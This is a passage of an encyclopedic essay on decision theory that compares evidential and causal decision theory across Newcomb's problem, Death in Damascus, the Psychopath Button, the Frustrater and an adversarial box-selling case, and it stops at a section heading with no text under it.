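# Coherence and exploitation in decision theory: choosing when your choice has been predicted

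## Predictors, decision theories and what coherence requires

A decision theory is a general rule that picks out, for any decision problem, the options that a rational agent may choose. In the best-known theories, the agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. These theories pick out the same options in everyday problems, but different ones when a predictor, someone who forecasts the agent's choice, has already set the payoffs to fit the forecast. Philosophers disagree about what an agent should do in a single encounter with a predictor. They also disagree about coherence, which is agreement among a theory's verdicts on related problems, and about the losses an agent may suffer without it.

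### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A highly reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to one-box and left it empty if she expected you to two-box.

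The argument for one-boxing is that the predictor very probably foresaw your choice, so you will probably get $1,000,000 if you take only the opaque box and $1,000 if you take both. The argument for two-boxing is that the predictor has already finished her work, so your choice can't change what is in the boxes, and whatever the opaque box contains, the two together contain $1,000 more. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

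Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states conditions that discussions often omit. The predictor cannot see the future. She examines you and fills the boxes before you get ample time to think. If you did your thinking first, it could causally influence her forecast, and the two arguments might no longer conflict. The predictor is right equally often about one-boxers and two-boxers. Nothing you know about yourself, including how your deliberation is going, changes how likely you think she is to be right given what you end up doing. You care only about the money from this one round.

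With these sums, the argument for one-boxing works once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, because the better chance of a million then outweighs the sure thousand. Neal uses this low threshold to describe versions of the problem that someone could stage today by exploiting statistical patterns in how people choose. He disagrees with Arif Ahmed, a defender of one-boxing who regards the problem as science fiction that no real person will ever face.

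### Two ways to calculate

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow uses a smaller version with easy arithmetic. You must take exactly one of two boxes, L (for "less") or M (for "more"), and their contents depend on which box the predictor expected you to take.

| | Predictor expected L | Predictor expected M |
|---|---|---|
| You take L | $100 | $0 |
| You take M | $110 | $10 |

Her forecasts are 90% reliable: whichever box you take, there is a 90% chance that she expected you to take it.

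Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by their expected value conditional on your choosing them. Write V(X) for the value it assigns to an option X:

V(X) = Σ P(K | X) · D(X and K)

The sum runs over the states, each written K. A state is a way the world may be that your present choice cannot causally affect, and here there are two, one for each forecast. P(K | X) is your probability for the state given that you choose X. D(X and K) measures how much you want what you would get by choosing X in that state, which for simplicity is just the number of dollars. So:

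V(L) = 0.9 · 100 + 0.1 · 0 = 90

V(M) = 0.1 · 110 + 0.9 · 10 = 20

A follower of EDT takes L. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the same desires and the same states but does not condition the probabilities of the states on the choice:

U(X) = Σ P(K) · D(X and K)

Let p be your probability that the predictor expected L. Then U(L) = 100p, and U(M) = 110p + 10(1 − p) = 100p + 10. U(M) is $10 higher than U(L) for any value of p, so a follower of CDT takes M.

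While you deliberate, you assign some probability q to taking L. Probabilities you assign to your own options are called act probabilities. Since the predictor is 90% reliable, p equals 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), so U(L) is 10 + 80q and U(M) is 20 + 80q. If you are sure you will take L, the CDT values are 90 for L and 100 for M. If you are sure you will take M, they are 10 for L and 20 for M. The EDT value of each option is its CDT value when you are certain of choosing it, which is 90 for L and 20 for M. A follower of EDT therefore compares values from two different states of mind, while a follower of CDT compares values within a single state of mind, where M's value is always 10 higher.

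The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* draws the same distinction, calling an act auspicious if it brings good news about the world and efficacious if it brings about good results. Taking L is auspicious because it is a sign that the predictor was generous, but it is not efficacious because whether she was generous is already settled.

Strictly, "CDT" names a family of theories, so an objection to one may not apply to the others. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, treats all of them as sharing the commitment to take an option if it does better than its rival whichever forecast the predictor made. This settles Newcomb's problem, but not cases where one option is better under one forecast and the other is better under the other. Weatherson finds four answers to those cases in the current literature. Some causal theorists use EDT's comparison,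 some add up each option's payoffs under both forecasts and compare the totals, some permit either choice, and some let the answer depend on the agent's act probabilities at the start of deliberation.

### Five demands under one name

Neither calculation contains an error, so a critic who wants to show that one of the theories is mistaken needs another argument. One option is to examine whether the theory's verdicts on different problems fit together coherently. The term "coherence" is used for at least five separate demands.

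The usual principle for agreement across menus is the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives (IIA), according to which adding an irrelevant option cannot make an impermissible option permissible. Gallow retells an old story in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser is offered steak or chicken and orders steak, then switches to chicken when the waiter adds that there is also fish.

A theory may also have to satisfy dynamic consistency, the requirement that a plan is rational to adopt if and only if each of its steps is rational to carry out. Suppose that the player in Gallow's game may look inside both boxes before choosing, and that the predictor still forecasts the final choice just as accurately. Before the player looks, EDT favours the plan "look, then take L", worth 90, over "look, then take M", worth 20. But once he has looked, EDT favours M whatever he has seen.

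An agent may also choose differently when several choices are treated as one. For example, he might be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not, but refuse to buy the two together for $1.20 because he can see that the pair is worth exactly $1.

Act probabilities also raise a separate difficulty within a single choice. Suppose a predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes she expected you to leave behind. As you incline towards the left-hand box, you become more confident that the money is in the right-hand one, so CDT recommends the right-hand box. If you then incline towards that box, CDT recommends the left-hand one. Gallow calls such decisions self-undermining. A theory is stable if its verdicts do not depend on the agent's act probabilities. EDT is stable because P(K | X) stays the same however your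 inclinations change.

The last demand is that a theory be self-recommending, meaning that it picks itself when the agent asks which theory to adopt. Suppose that you can decide today which theory you will follow tomorrow, and that the predictor in Gallow's game will not examine you until tonight. Adopting EDT would now cause her to expect L and stock the boxes accordingly, so CDT favours switching to EDT, because you can expect 90 if you switch and 20 if you don't.

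A theory can meet one of these demands and fail another. EDT is stable, but it is inconsistent over time in the case where the player looks. CDT favours M both before and after the look, yet is unstable over the two boxes with the single $100. A critic who calls a theory incoherent therefore has to say which kind of incoherence he means and give a reason to think that the disagreement is a fault. The man who switches to chicken may seem silly, but a defender can always reply that he learns something about the kitchen from seeing fish on the menu.

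### Exploitation and Dutch books

A less impressionistic test is whether an agent can be made to lose money. An agent is exploited when he voluntarily takes a certain or expected loss that he could have declined at no cost. A Dutch book is a set of offers, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. A bookmaker can make one against the buyer of rain tickets by selling him the first ticket and then the second, for a total of $1.20, and paying out $1 whether or not it rains.

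Dutch books began as a test of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, and reports that Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief coherent when they do not allow a Dutch book. The underlying theorem says that if the prices at which an agent will buy or sell bets violate the axioms of probability, as the ticket buyer's two 60-cent prices do, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. A converse theorem says that prices which obey the axioms rule out such a guaranteed loss, given suitable limits on the bets. Without the converse, there would be little point in obeying the axioms, since the agent would face sure losses either way. The loss is guaranteed only if the agent and a bookmaker place and settle the bets, which may never happen.

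An agent in a predictor problem may have coherent probabilities. In that case, the critic is testing the rule the agent uses to turn those probabilities into choices. Whether a sure loss shows that the rule is irrational is a separate, disputed question.

An expected loss is a weaker objection to a decision theory than a sure loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) note in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that EDT and CDT disagree precisely about the meaning of "expectation". A causal theorist who is told that his purchase has negative expected value can therefore reply that it may have had positive expected value by his own formula. He cannot give this reply if he loses money in every state.

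A test of this kind is fair only if the agent knows the rules, including any offers still to come, and can decline without losing anything. Someone who makes an unannounced offer halfway through can profit even from people with sound principles, so losing to him is not evidence against those principles. Neither is losing money to a robber, since the victim can't freely refuse. In a proper Dutch book, the agent could have kept his money by refusing to bet, so we need to explain why his own theory led him to accept.

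In a fair test, the bookmaker must also know no more than the agent, because someone who has already heard the result of a race can take money from any punter who has not, however sound the punter's reasoning. In a predictor problem, a seller who forecast the buyer's choice herself would have information that the buyer lacks. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore have a third party make the forecast, fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed. The seller never looks inside, so she and the buyer know the same about the contents.

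### Why ain'cha rich?

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so smart, a question Lewis took as the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* Nobody disputes the arithmetic behind this question. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* gives the expected return with a 90% reliable predictor as $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

The two-boxer earns less, but he is still not exploited, because he leaves with at least $1,000 more than he brought. One-boxing would have left him $1,000 worse off, whichever forecast the predictor had made. An entry fee would not make him lose money either. As Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, a causal theorist can foresee that his opaque box will be empty, so he will not pay more than $1,000 to play. He does worse only than other people, for whom the predictor set out more money. No theory could pass a test that required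 the highest earnings in every problem, because for any theory one can invent a problem that rewards people simply for following a different one.

Evidentialists may concede all this and still think that the comparison gives EDT some support. Wells points out that the argument "one-boxing has the higher expected return, and rational agents maximise expected return" assumes what it should prove, because "expected return" here is just the quantity V in EDT's formula. He thinks it better to read the evidentialists' argument as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT end up richer on average in Newcomb's problem, and on this reading the best explanation is that EDT gives the better advice.

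The causalist has another explanation. Lewis argues that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million. There were no millions to be had by the time they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early causal theorists, he concludes that a good enough predictor who wants to reward predicted irrationality can ensure that the irrational do well.

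Wells supports this with a parallel case. In Bluecomb the boxes are as before, but the million depends on whether an observer judged yesterday that you have blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to one-box and everyone else tends to two-box, the one-boxers grow rich, but nobody would credit their judgement, since each of them gives up $1,000 every time. If Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers usually have, then on Wells's view that property plays the same role as blue eyes.

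The parallel is good, but an evidentialist can resist it. EDT favours two-boxing in Bluecomb, because you already know your eye colour and your choice tells you nothing more about it. The evidentialist can therefore agree that rational agents sometimes end up poorer than irrational ones, but deny that this happens in Newcomb's problem, where your choice is evidence about what was predicted.

Wells thinks comparing people's earnings is fair only if they had equal opportunities, which Newcomb's predictor does not provide. As an example of a fair comparison, he describes a box that contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, depending on the toss of a fair coin, which you may take for free or buy for $3,000. On average, people who take it for free gain $1,000 and people who buy it lose $2,000. The difference reflects badly on the buyers because everyone faced the same odds.

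Causalists defend two-boxing by saying that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* challenges this defence with stories in which someone stands ready to interfere if an agent is about to choose differently, but never has to. Many philosophers hold that such an agent lacks alternatives in a particular sense, and the paper claims that anyone who agrees can no longer use the causalist's defence. *Newcomb University* finds a similar weakness in the notion of an "available outcome", because a causalist may say that only poor outcomes were available to him, but an opponent may offer a rival account of availability.

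Lewis, a committed two-boxer, did not think he had won the argument, which he called a standoff. He asked whether evidentialists must at least accept that a predictor can enrich the irrational, whatever rationality turns out to be. He tried to show this with a predictor who announces that she will leave a million exactly when she expects the subject to make the choice that EDT condemns. If EDT condemns one-boxing, then one-boxing is the probable route to a million, so EDT favours it. If EDT condemns two-boxing, then two-boxing is the probable route to a million, so EDT favours that instead. If EDT condemns neither, she never leaves a million, and two-boxing wins by the $1,000 in the transparent box, so EDT does condemn one-boxing. Every case ends in contradiction, so no such predictor is possible. In a single choice, a follower of EDT cannot foresee that his theory's advice will leave him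 poorer, and he can consistently go on treating the two-boxer's poverty as a mark against CDT.

Weatherson thinks that evidentialists should drop the argument anyway, because it can be used against them in problems with more than one stage. In his example, a player sees a coin land and then calls "up" or "down", and a demon who has predicted the player's strategy tries to guess the coin from the call. Followers of EDT average 42 units, while followers of the causal theory that Gallow defends average 127. The two groups differ only in what they call after tails, yet cutting one of the prizes for heads from 400 to anything between 0 and 60 would put the evidentialists ahead. So the ranking depends on a prize that is not at stake in the only decision on which the theories disagree. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise grants that evidentialists get rich in Newcomb problems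 but denies that this vindicates them, since their success does not generalise.

Earning less and losing money voluntarily also differ in practice. Oesterheld and Conitzer remark that even someone who believes one-boxing is right might keep to CDT without much worry, because he will probably never face Newcomb's problem, so the million he forgoes there costs him almost nothing in expectation. But if a problem leads followers of CDT to hand over their own money, whoever stands to receive that money has a reason to set the problem up.

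## Death in Damascus: advice that changes as it is followed

CDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem whatever you believe about the forecast, so your act probabilities don't affect its advice. They matter a great deal when each option is better under a different forecast. The standard example comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 paper, which also introduced CDT. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, dates versions of the story to the ninth century.

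Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death fills in an appointment book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions. The man will die tomorrow if and only if the book names the city he is in. He can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo, and nothing he does now can change the entry.

Say that Death's predictions are 90% accurate, that survival is worth 1 and that death is worth 0. Let p be the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo. His probability that the book says "Aleppo" is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. He survives in Damascus if the book says "Aleppo", and he survives in Aleppo if it says "Damascus", so CDT gives these values:

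U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8p

U(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8p

If he is sure that he will stay in Damascus, Damascus is worth 0.1 and Aleppo 0.9. If he is sure that he will ride to Aleppo, the values are reversed. Whichever city he leans towards looks worse, so CDT recommends the other one. EDT values each city at 0.1 throughout, so it remains indifferent between them.

Death in Damascus is therefore self-undermining in Gallow's sense, also called "self-frustrating". In a self-reinforcing decision, each option looks better as you become more confident that you will choose it. Suppose a 90% reliable predictor has put $100 in the left-hand box if she expected you to take that one, and $60 in the right-hand box if she expected you to take that one. If you are sure that you will take the right-hand box, CDT values it at $54 and the left at $10, so it recommends the right. If you are sure that you will take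 the left-hand box, CDT values it at $90 and the right at $6, so it recommends the left. Its advice depends on your act probabilities here too, but you would hardly notice, because you never get a reason to change your mind. That may be worse for you than wavering, since people who take the right-hand box average $36 less than people who take the left.

### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, proposed that an agent should choose by the value she expects to assign to her options after deciding, rather than the value she assigns now (Khan 2023, *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*). Applied to CDT, this means an option is ratifiable if CDT still rates it best once the agent is sure she will choose it. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not. In the example with $100 and $60, both boxes are ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, neither city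 is, so a rule that permits only ratifiable options would forbid the man both to stay and to leave.

Harper pointed out in 1986 that a 50–50 mixture of the two is ratifiable. If the man is sure that he will choose his city by tossing a fair coin, he has no more reason to expect Death in one city than in the other, and neither city looks better than the toss. Armendt thinks that tossing a coin may be a good idea, but warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding an option to it. Paul Weirich rules out the option with a version in which Death can tell when someone uses a chance device and interrupts his appointments to find that person wherever he is.

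### Deliberation and equilibrium

Brian Skyrms, another early causal theorist, looked at what happens if the man keeps thinking. The man works out the CDT values of the two cities, becomes somewhat more confident that he will go to the better one, revises his beliefs about the appointment book accordingly, and works out the values again. Skyrms says such a process "seeks the good", meaning that the man raises the probability of an option only if it looks better than what he currently expects from the decision as a whole.

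Suppose that in each round the man shifts his probability towards the better city by the difference between the two values. If he starts at p = 0.2, Aleppo is worth 0.74 and Damascus 0.26, so p rises by 0.48 to 0.68. Now Damascus looks better, so p falls to 0.39, then moves to 0.56 and 0.46. The swings shrink until p settles at 0.5, where both cities are worth 0.5 and he has no reason to shift it again. This resting point is a deliberational equilibrium. Armendt notes that someone who adjusts his probabilities continuously rather than in jumps gets there without swings. A self-reinforcing decision also has a point where the values tie, but the slightest lean to one side then grows until the person is certain of his choice.

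Causal theorists agree on the calculations but disagree about how the man should use them. Skyrms thinks the man will probably have reached equilibrium by the time he must act. If he hasn't, his present values are still his best estimate of the values he will have when he acts. Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person is in equilibrium from the start, and treats the process of deliberation only as a way of showing that an equilibrium exists. He equates being in equilibrium with performing a mixed act, so on his view the man goes to Aleppo with probability 0.5. James Joyce requires the man to take in all the free information relevant to his decision before making it. The man's own deliberation keeps supplying such information until the two cities tie, and then he may pick either one.

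Armendt thinks CDT needs no such additions. Under CDT, the rational option at any moment is the one that is best by the agent's beliefs at that moment, and an agent who has to act before reaching equilibrium can rationally do what looks best then. Deliberation takes valuable time, and the equilibrium can be hard to find when the payoffs are uneven, so Armendt recommends that people who recognise a problem of this kind take a shortcut and just pick an option.

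In the original case this disagreement has little practical importance, because all the views allow the man to end up in either city. The 0.5 is the value of each city according to his beliefs while he has no idea which one he will pick. It is not his chance of surviving, since he knows that Death will be in whichever city he goes to with probability 0.9.

Evidentialists have also appealed to deliberation to try to show that EDT, properly applied, gives the causalist's answers. Ellery Eells argued that any common cause of your choice and the prediction can affect your choice only through your beliefs and desires. If you knew these completely, your choice would give you no further evidence about what was predicted. Simon Huttegger developed this idea into a model of deliberation. Your act probabilities move towards the option with the higher expected value, as in Skyrms's model, while your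 probabilities for the state conditional on each option converge, until your choice is no longer evidence about the state. In Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist who deliberates this way ends up taking both boxes.

Khan tested Huttegger's process on a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10, death 0 and the ride to Aleppo −1. Let s be the agent's probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and f her probability that he is there given that she flees. Staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10f, so the two tie when s + f = 0.9. If s and f move toward each other by equal amounts, which Khan considers the most plausible way for them to converge, their sum never changes. An agent who starts with a sum above 0.9 therefore ends up certain to stay, and one who starts below it ends up certain to flee. With a 99% accurate Death, s starts at 0.01 and f at 0.99,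 so their sum is 1 and she stays.

The deliberating causalist settles instead on a probability of fleeing a little below one half. (Khan gives 0.474, though her payoffs seem to yield about 0.449.) The evidentialist reaches the same probability only if her starting point, or the relative speed of the two parts of the process, is exactly right. Newcomb's problem is easier because whether the options tie there depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities. That difference shrinks to zero as they converge, so the evidentialist ends up two-boxing wherever she starts. So Huttegger's process does not generally reconcile the two theories when the decision is self-frustrating, and an evidentialist who adopts it loses the fixed conditional probabilities that kept EDT's advice steady.

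### Dicing with Death

Arif Ahmed added a merchant to the story in 2014. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a fair coin that sends the man to Aleppo if it lands heads and to Damascus if it lands tails. Death can predict whether the man will accept, but not how the coin will land. Anyone who accepts therefore has a 50% chance of survival, compared with 10% for people who choose a city themselves.

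Under CDT, the man should refuse the coin. Each city's value is his probability that Death is in the other. Death is in one of the two cities, so these values sum to 1, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. The coin is worth 0.5 minus the fee, so at least one city is worth more than the coin, whatever the man believes and however small the fee.

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, defends CDT against this case. He accepts the calculation but denies that paying for the toss is the only rational choice, since the man could toss his own coin or randomise in his head, as Harper suggested. This explains why the man might turn the merchant away, but it doesn't make CDT recommend randomising. A free toss is worth exactly 0.5, so it ties with the two cities at equilibrium and is worth less than one of them everywhere else.

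Lu also doubts that anyone could coherently believe the story. Once the man's deliberation reaches the tie, he has no reason to pick one city over the other, and even he can't foresee which he will pick, so it is unclear how Death could. Death might extrapolate from the man's past journeys, but the man has never planned one under a threat like this. If Death simulates the man's reasoning instead, the simulation stops at the tie.

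I don't think this doubt weakens Ahmed's argument as much as Lu hopes. Someone may choose a city for no reason and still follow a pattern that others can learn, and Ahmed's argument needs only a weak pattern. If Death is right only 55% of the time, people who choose a city survive 45% of the time, so paying for a coin toss is still better at any fee below 0.05.

Lu's other argument compares two penalty kicks. In the first, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by reading the kicker's face and muscles up to the last moment. The kicker has a gadget that will randomise the direction of his shot but leave a small scar on his hand. He should use it, as CDT recommends, because it stops the goalkeeper from reading him. In the second, an equally successful goalkeeper chooses a side as soon as the kicker walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would not help the kicker here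 and would still scar him. He suspects that people who want to pay the merchant are imagining Death as the first goalkeeper, when Death is like the second.

The comparison does identify one way the story could mislead us. But kickers who use the gadget against the goalkeeper with closed eyes will score half the time, and kickers who don't will score once in a hundred. Anyone persuaded by that sort of record in Damascus will be persuaded by it here too, and will use the gadget. Lu grants that causal theorists do badly if the case is genuine and they can't randomise for free, but he blames the situation, much as Lewis did in Newcomb's problem.

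Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, gives a more direct reply for the case where the coin is free. If the man goes to Aleppo, his objective chance of dying is already either 1 or 0, depending on what is in the book, and he doesn't know which. The coin replaces that chance with 0.5, which halves it if it was 1 but raises it if it was 0. At equilibrium he thinks these equally likely, so he has no reason to prefer the coin. This fairly states what a causalist believes at equilibrium, but it leaves out the man's knowledge that, once he has gone to Aleppo, the chance was probably 1. The two sides disagree about whether he may use that knowledge. *Cheating Death in Damascus* sides with Ahmed. It argues that CDT's hypotheses about what depends on the agent's choice are too impoverished, and proposes functional decision theory as a replacement.

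### The Psychopath Button

In Death in Damascus the two cities are equally good, so nobody minds much which one CDT recommends. Andy Egan looked for cases in which one option seems plainly wrong. In the best known of them, from 2007, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would much rather live alongside psychopaths than die. Solomon attaches these numbers:

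| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| He presses | −1000 | 100 |
| He does not press | 0 | 0 |

Paul's probability that he is a psychopath is 0.9 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he doesn't. EDT values pressing at −890 and recommends against it. For CDT, let p now be his probability that he will press. His probability of being a psychopath is then 0.05 + 0.85p, and pressing is worth 45 − 935p. If he is sure at first that he won't press, pressing is worth 45 and CDT recommends it. If he becomes sure that he will press, it is worth −890 and CDT recommends against it. Neither option is ratifiable, and deliberation settles where p is about 0.05.

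Egan thinks it is irrational to choose an option that you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, and he thinks CDT endorses doing so. Armendt replies to Egan's companion case, Murder Lesion, in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. She is a good shot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss, and missing would be very bad for her. While she thinks she probably won't shoot, she also thinks she probably has no lesion, so CDT endorses shooting. Once she leans toward shooting, she comes to think she has the lesion, and CDT endorses not shooting. According to Armendt, Egan still treats CDT as endorsing shooting after Mary's beliefs have changed.

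Armendt adds that Egan stops Mary's deliberation at a convenient point. If Mary now resolves not to shoot, she regains confidence in her aim, and shooting looks better again. Likewise, when Paul is confident that he won't press the button, he is also confident that he is not a psychopath, so he believes that refraining causes the worse outcome. Egan's principle therefore rules out refraining as well as pressing, and something else must explain why so many people think Paul should not press.

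The replies are harder to accept when we ask what Paul may do. On Armendt's view, Paul is right to press if he acts immediately on his initial beliefs. On Joyce's view, he must first deliberate to equilibrium, where the two options tie, so he may still press even though it will very probably kill him. Arntzenius has him press with a probability of about 5%. Paul also cannot follow Armendt's shortcut by tossing a fair coin, because the options tie only while he thinks he is very unlikely to press. If he plans to let the coin decide, and pressing because of a coin toss is still evidence of psychopathy, then p is 0.5 and the value of pressing falls to about −420.

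Solomon instead attributes people's judgment that Paul should refrain to risk aversion. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets an agent care about the spread of an option's possible outcomes as well as their average. You start with the value of the worst outcome, then add the increase in value from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function that represents your attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected value. If r(x) = x², small chances of doing well count for less. Pressing is then worth −1000 + 1100 · 0.95², or −7.25, even when Paul is sure that he won't press. Refraining is therefore better from the start, and pressing only looks worse as he becomes more inclined to press, so the instability disappears.

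A risk-averse Paul would still press the button if he were sure enough that he was not a psychopath. Solomon regards this as a merit, because a theory that forbade ever risking death for some benefit would be absurd.

### The Frustrater

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells designed a case in 2019 with a safe option. You may take box A, box B or an envelope that contains $40. The Frustrater, a reliable predictor, has divided $100 between the boxes according to her forecast:

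| | Expected A | Expected B | Expected the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| You take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| You take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| You take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells think that you should take the envelope, which is worth $40, but CDT never permits it. The two boxes contain $100 between them whatever the Frustrater predicted, so their expected values sum to $100 and at least one box is worth $50 or more. The argument has the same form as the one against Ahmed's coin. Deliberating doesn't lead you to the envelope either, because your probability of taking it falls to zero. But if the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and spreads her mistakes evenly, people who take a box average $7.50, while people who take the envelope get $40.

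Solomon again replies that we are drawn to the envelope because it is safe. Suppose you think it 50% likely that the predictor expected the envelope and 25% likely that she expected each box. With r(x) = x², each box is worth 50 · (0.75² + 0.25²), or $31.25, so a risk-averse follower of CDT takes the envelope. If he deliberates, he settles where all three options tie and he gives the envelope a probability of about 0.85. Solomon is neutral about whether risk aversion is rational when the payoffs already measure everything you care about. A causalist who thinks it is can adopt Buchak's theory and take the envelope, while one who thinks it isn't can say that being drawn to the envelope is a familiar mistake, which people also make in choices without a predictor.

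This makes taking the envelope permissible, which is less than Spencer and Wells want. It also doesn't make taking the envelope ratifiable. Once you are sure you will take it, you are 90% confident that each box holds $50, and even with r(x) = x² a box is worth about $45.

Solomon's explanation also depends on the third option being safe. As he acknowledges, Ahmed's coin is as risky as the cities, so aversion to risk gives no reason to prefer it. He uses this difference to argue against Joyce's claim that the two cases are equivalent, and he welcomes the limit it places on his explanation. But many people want to toss the coin as well as take the envelope, and the thought that the other options nearly always turn out badly would explain both preferences.

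In 2021, Spencer made the Frustrater a harder case for CDT by adding a choice before it. An agent can enter Room 1 and receive $35, or enter Room 2 and face the Frustrater. A risk-neutral follower of CDT foresees that he would take one of the boxes in Room 2. Because he isn't choosing a box yet, he estimates its payoff as he would any future event, and expects about $7.50. He therefore takes the $35, though he could have gotten $40 in Room 2. Spencer thinks this violates an obvious principle that if one option guarantees a certain amount and another leads to a choice where some option guarantees more, the agent should prefer the second.

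Solomon answers that a risk-averse follower of CDT would enter Room 2 because he would take the envelope. That is right if he is sure he would take it, but at the equilibrium Solomon describes, he is only 85% sure. If that is his real chance of taking the envelope, he has a 13% chance of leaving Room 2 with nothing. Entering is then worth about $30 by his own risk-weighted formula, so he would choose the $35 instead.

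### Fault or responsiveness

Armendt considers the worry that we shouldn't follow a theory that endorses an option, withdraws the endorsement and then reinstates it, and compares CDT to an adviser. You should stop listening to an adviser who changes his mind for no visible reason, but one who changes it because relevant news keeps arriving is doing his job. When the man in Damascus notices that he is inclined to leave, he learns something about the appointment book, and a theory should take that evidence into account. Armendt also points out that disliking the wavering doesn't help Mary work out which of her options is the rational one.

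He seems right that the changes are updates and not contradictions. But EDT also takes account of this evidence, by conditioning on each choice. Causalists decline to condition in this way because going to Aleppo can't alter the entry, which is the same reason they gave for taking two boxes. Describing that reason as attention to evidence will not persuade anyone who rejected it in the two-box case.

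Causalists also disagree about whether foreseeable regret counts against an act. Arntzenius thinks it does. Joyce and Armendt are less concerned, because in a self-frustrating decision you can foresee regretting whichever act you choose, and an objection that applies equally to every option doesn't help you choose.

Armendt's defence of changing advice doesn't answer some of the objections, because they concern advice that stays the same. CDT gives changing advice about Aleppo and Damascus, but it advises against Ahmed's coin at every stage of deliberation, and its risk-neutral form advises against the envelope just as consistently. The objection in these two cases is that an option with a much better record was available throughout, yet CDT never rated it best. A causalist has to reply, as two-boxers do, that the record is not a reason to choose that option.

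## Adversarial Offer: boxes sold by someone who predicts the buyer

A follower of CDT who meets the Frustrater averages $7.50 when he could have had $40, but he never leaves with less than he brought. Oesterheld and Conitzer change the prices so that he can. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller shows a buyer two boxes, B1 and B2, which cost $1 each. He may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday she forecast his choice and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy, so she filled both if she expected him to walk away. They agree that her forecasts are right 75% of the time. The buyer is risk-neutral, and he has no randomising device whose outcome she couldn't foresee. After the price of the box, he gains or loses these amounts:

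| | Expected B1 | Expected B2 | Expected neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| He buys B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| He buys neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A box that he buys contains $3 only if she did not predict that he would buy it, which has a probability of 25%. Under EDT, buying either box is therefore worth 0.25 · $3 − $1, or −$0.25, and walking away is worth $0, so a follower of EDT walks away.

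### Why CDT buys a box

CDT does not condition the forecast on the purchase. Let p1, p2 and p0 be the buyer's probabilities that the seller expected him to buy B1, B2 and neither. B1 contains money if she expected B2 or neither, and B2 contains money if she expected B1 or neither:

P(money in B1) = p0 + p2

P(money in B2) = p0 + p1

The two probabilities add up to 2p0 + p1 + p2. Since p0, p1 and p2 sum to 1, this total is 1 + p0, which is at least 1, so at least one of the two probabilities is 1/2 or more. The expected value of that box's contents is at least $1.50, so under CDT the expected gain from buying it is at least $0.50. Walking away gains nothing, so under CDT the buyer should buy a box, whatever he believes about the forecast.

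The buyer can't escape by resolving not to buy. Suppose the seller's wrong predictions are split evenly between the two options the buyer doesn't choose. If he is sure he will walk away, he thinks any given box is 87.5% likely to contain money, so by CDT his expected gain from buying it is about $1.63. If he is sure he will buy B1, his expected gain is −$0.25 from B1 and $1.63 from B2. Once he has paid for either box, he agrees with the seller that he has spent $1 on something worth 75 cents, and he could have foreseen this regret.

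A causalist still has an argument for buying a box. At least one box contains $3 whatever the seller predicted, so a buyer who walks away always passes up a possible $2 profit. The argument for two-boxing has a similar form, but it identifies the better option, whereas this one doesn't tell the buyer which box to take. Buying a particular box is the worst of his three options if the seller predicted he would buy it, and if he does buy it, the seller probably predicted that. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can say that one-boxing would have left him poorer, but a buyer who finds his box empty would have been $1 better off walking away and $3 better off buying the other box.

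The buyer also can't blame what was on offer, as Lewis's two-boxer does, because he could have kept his dollar. Followers of EDT usually get a better offer, since the seller tends to fill both boxes for them. But they take none of that money, so it can't explain why they finish ahead.

### How little the seller needs to know

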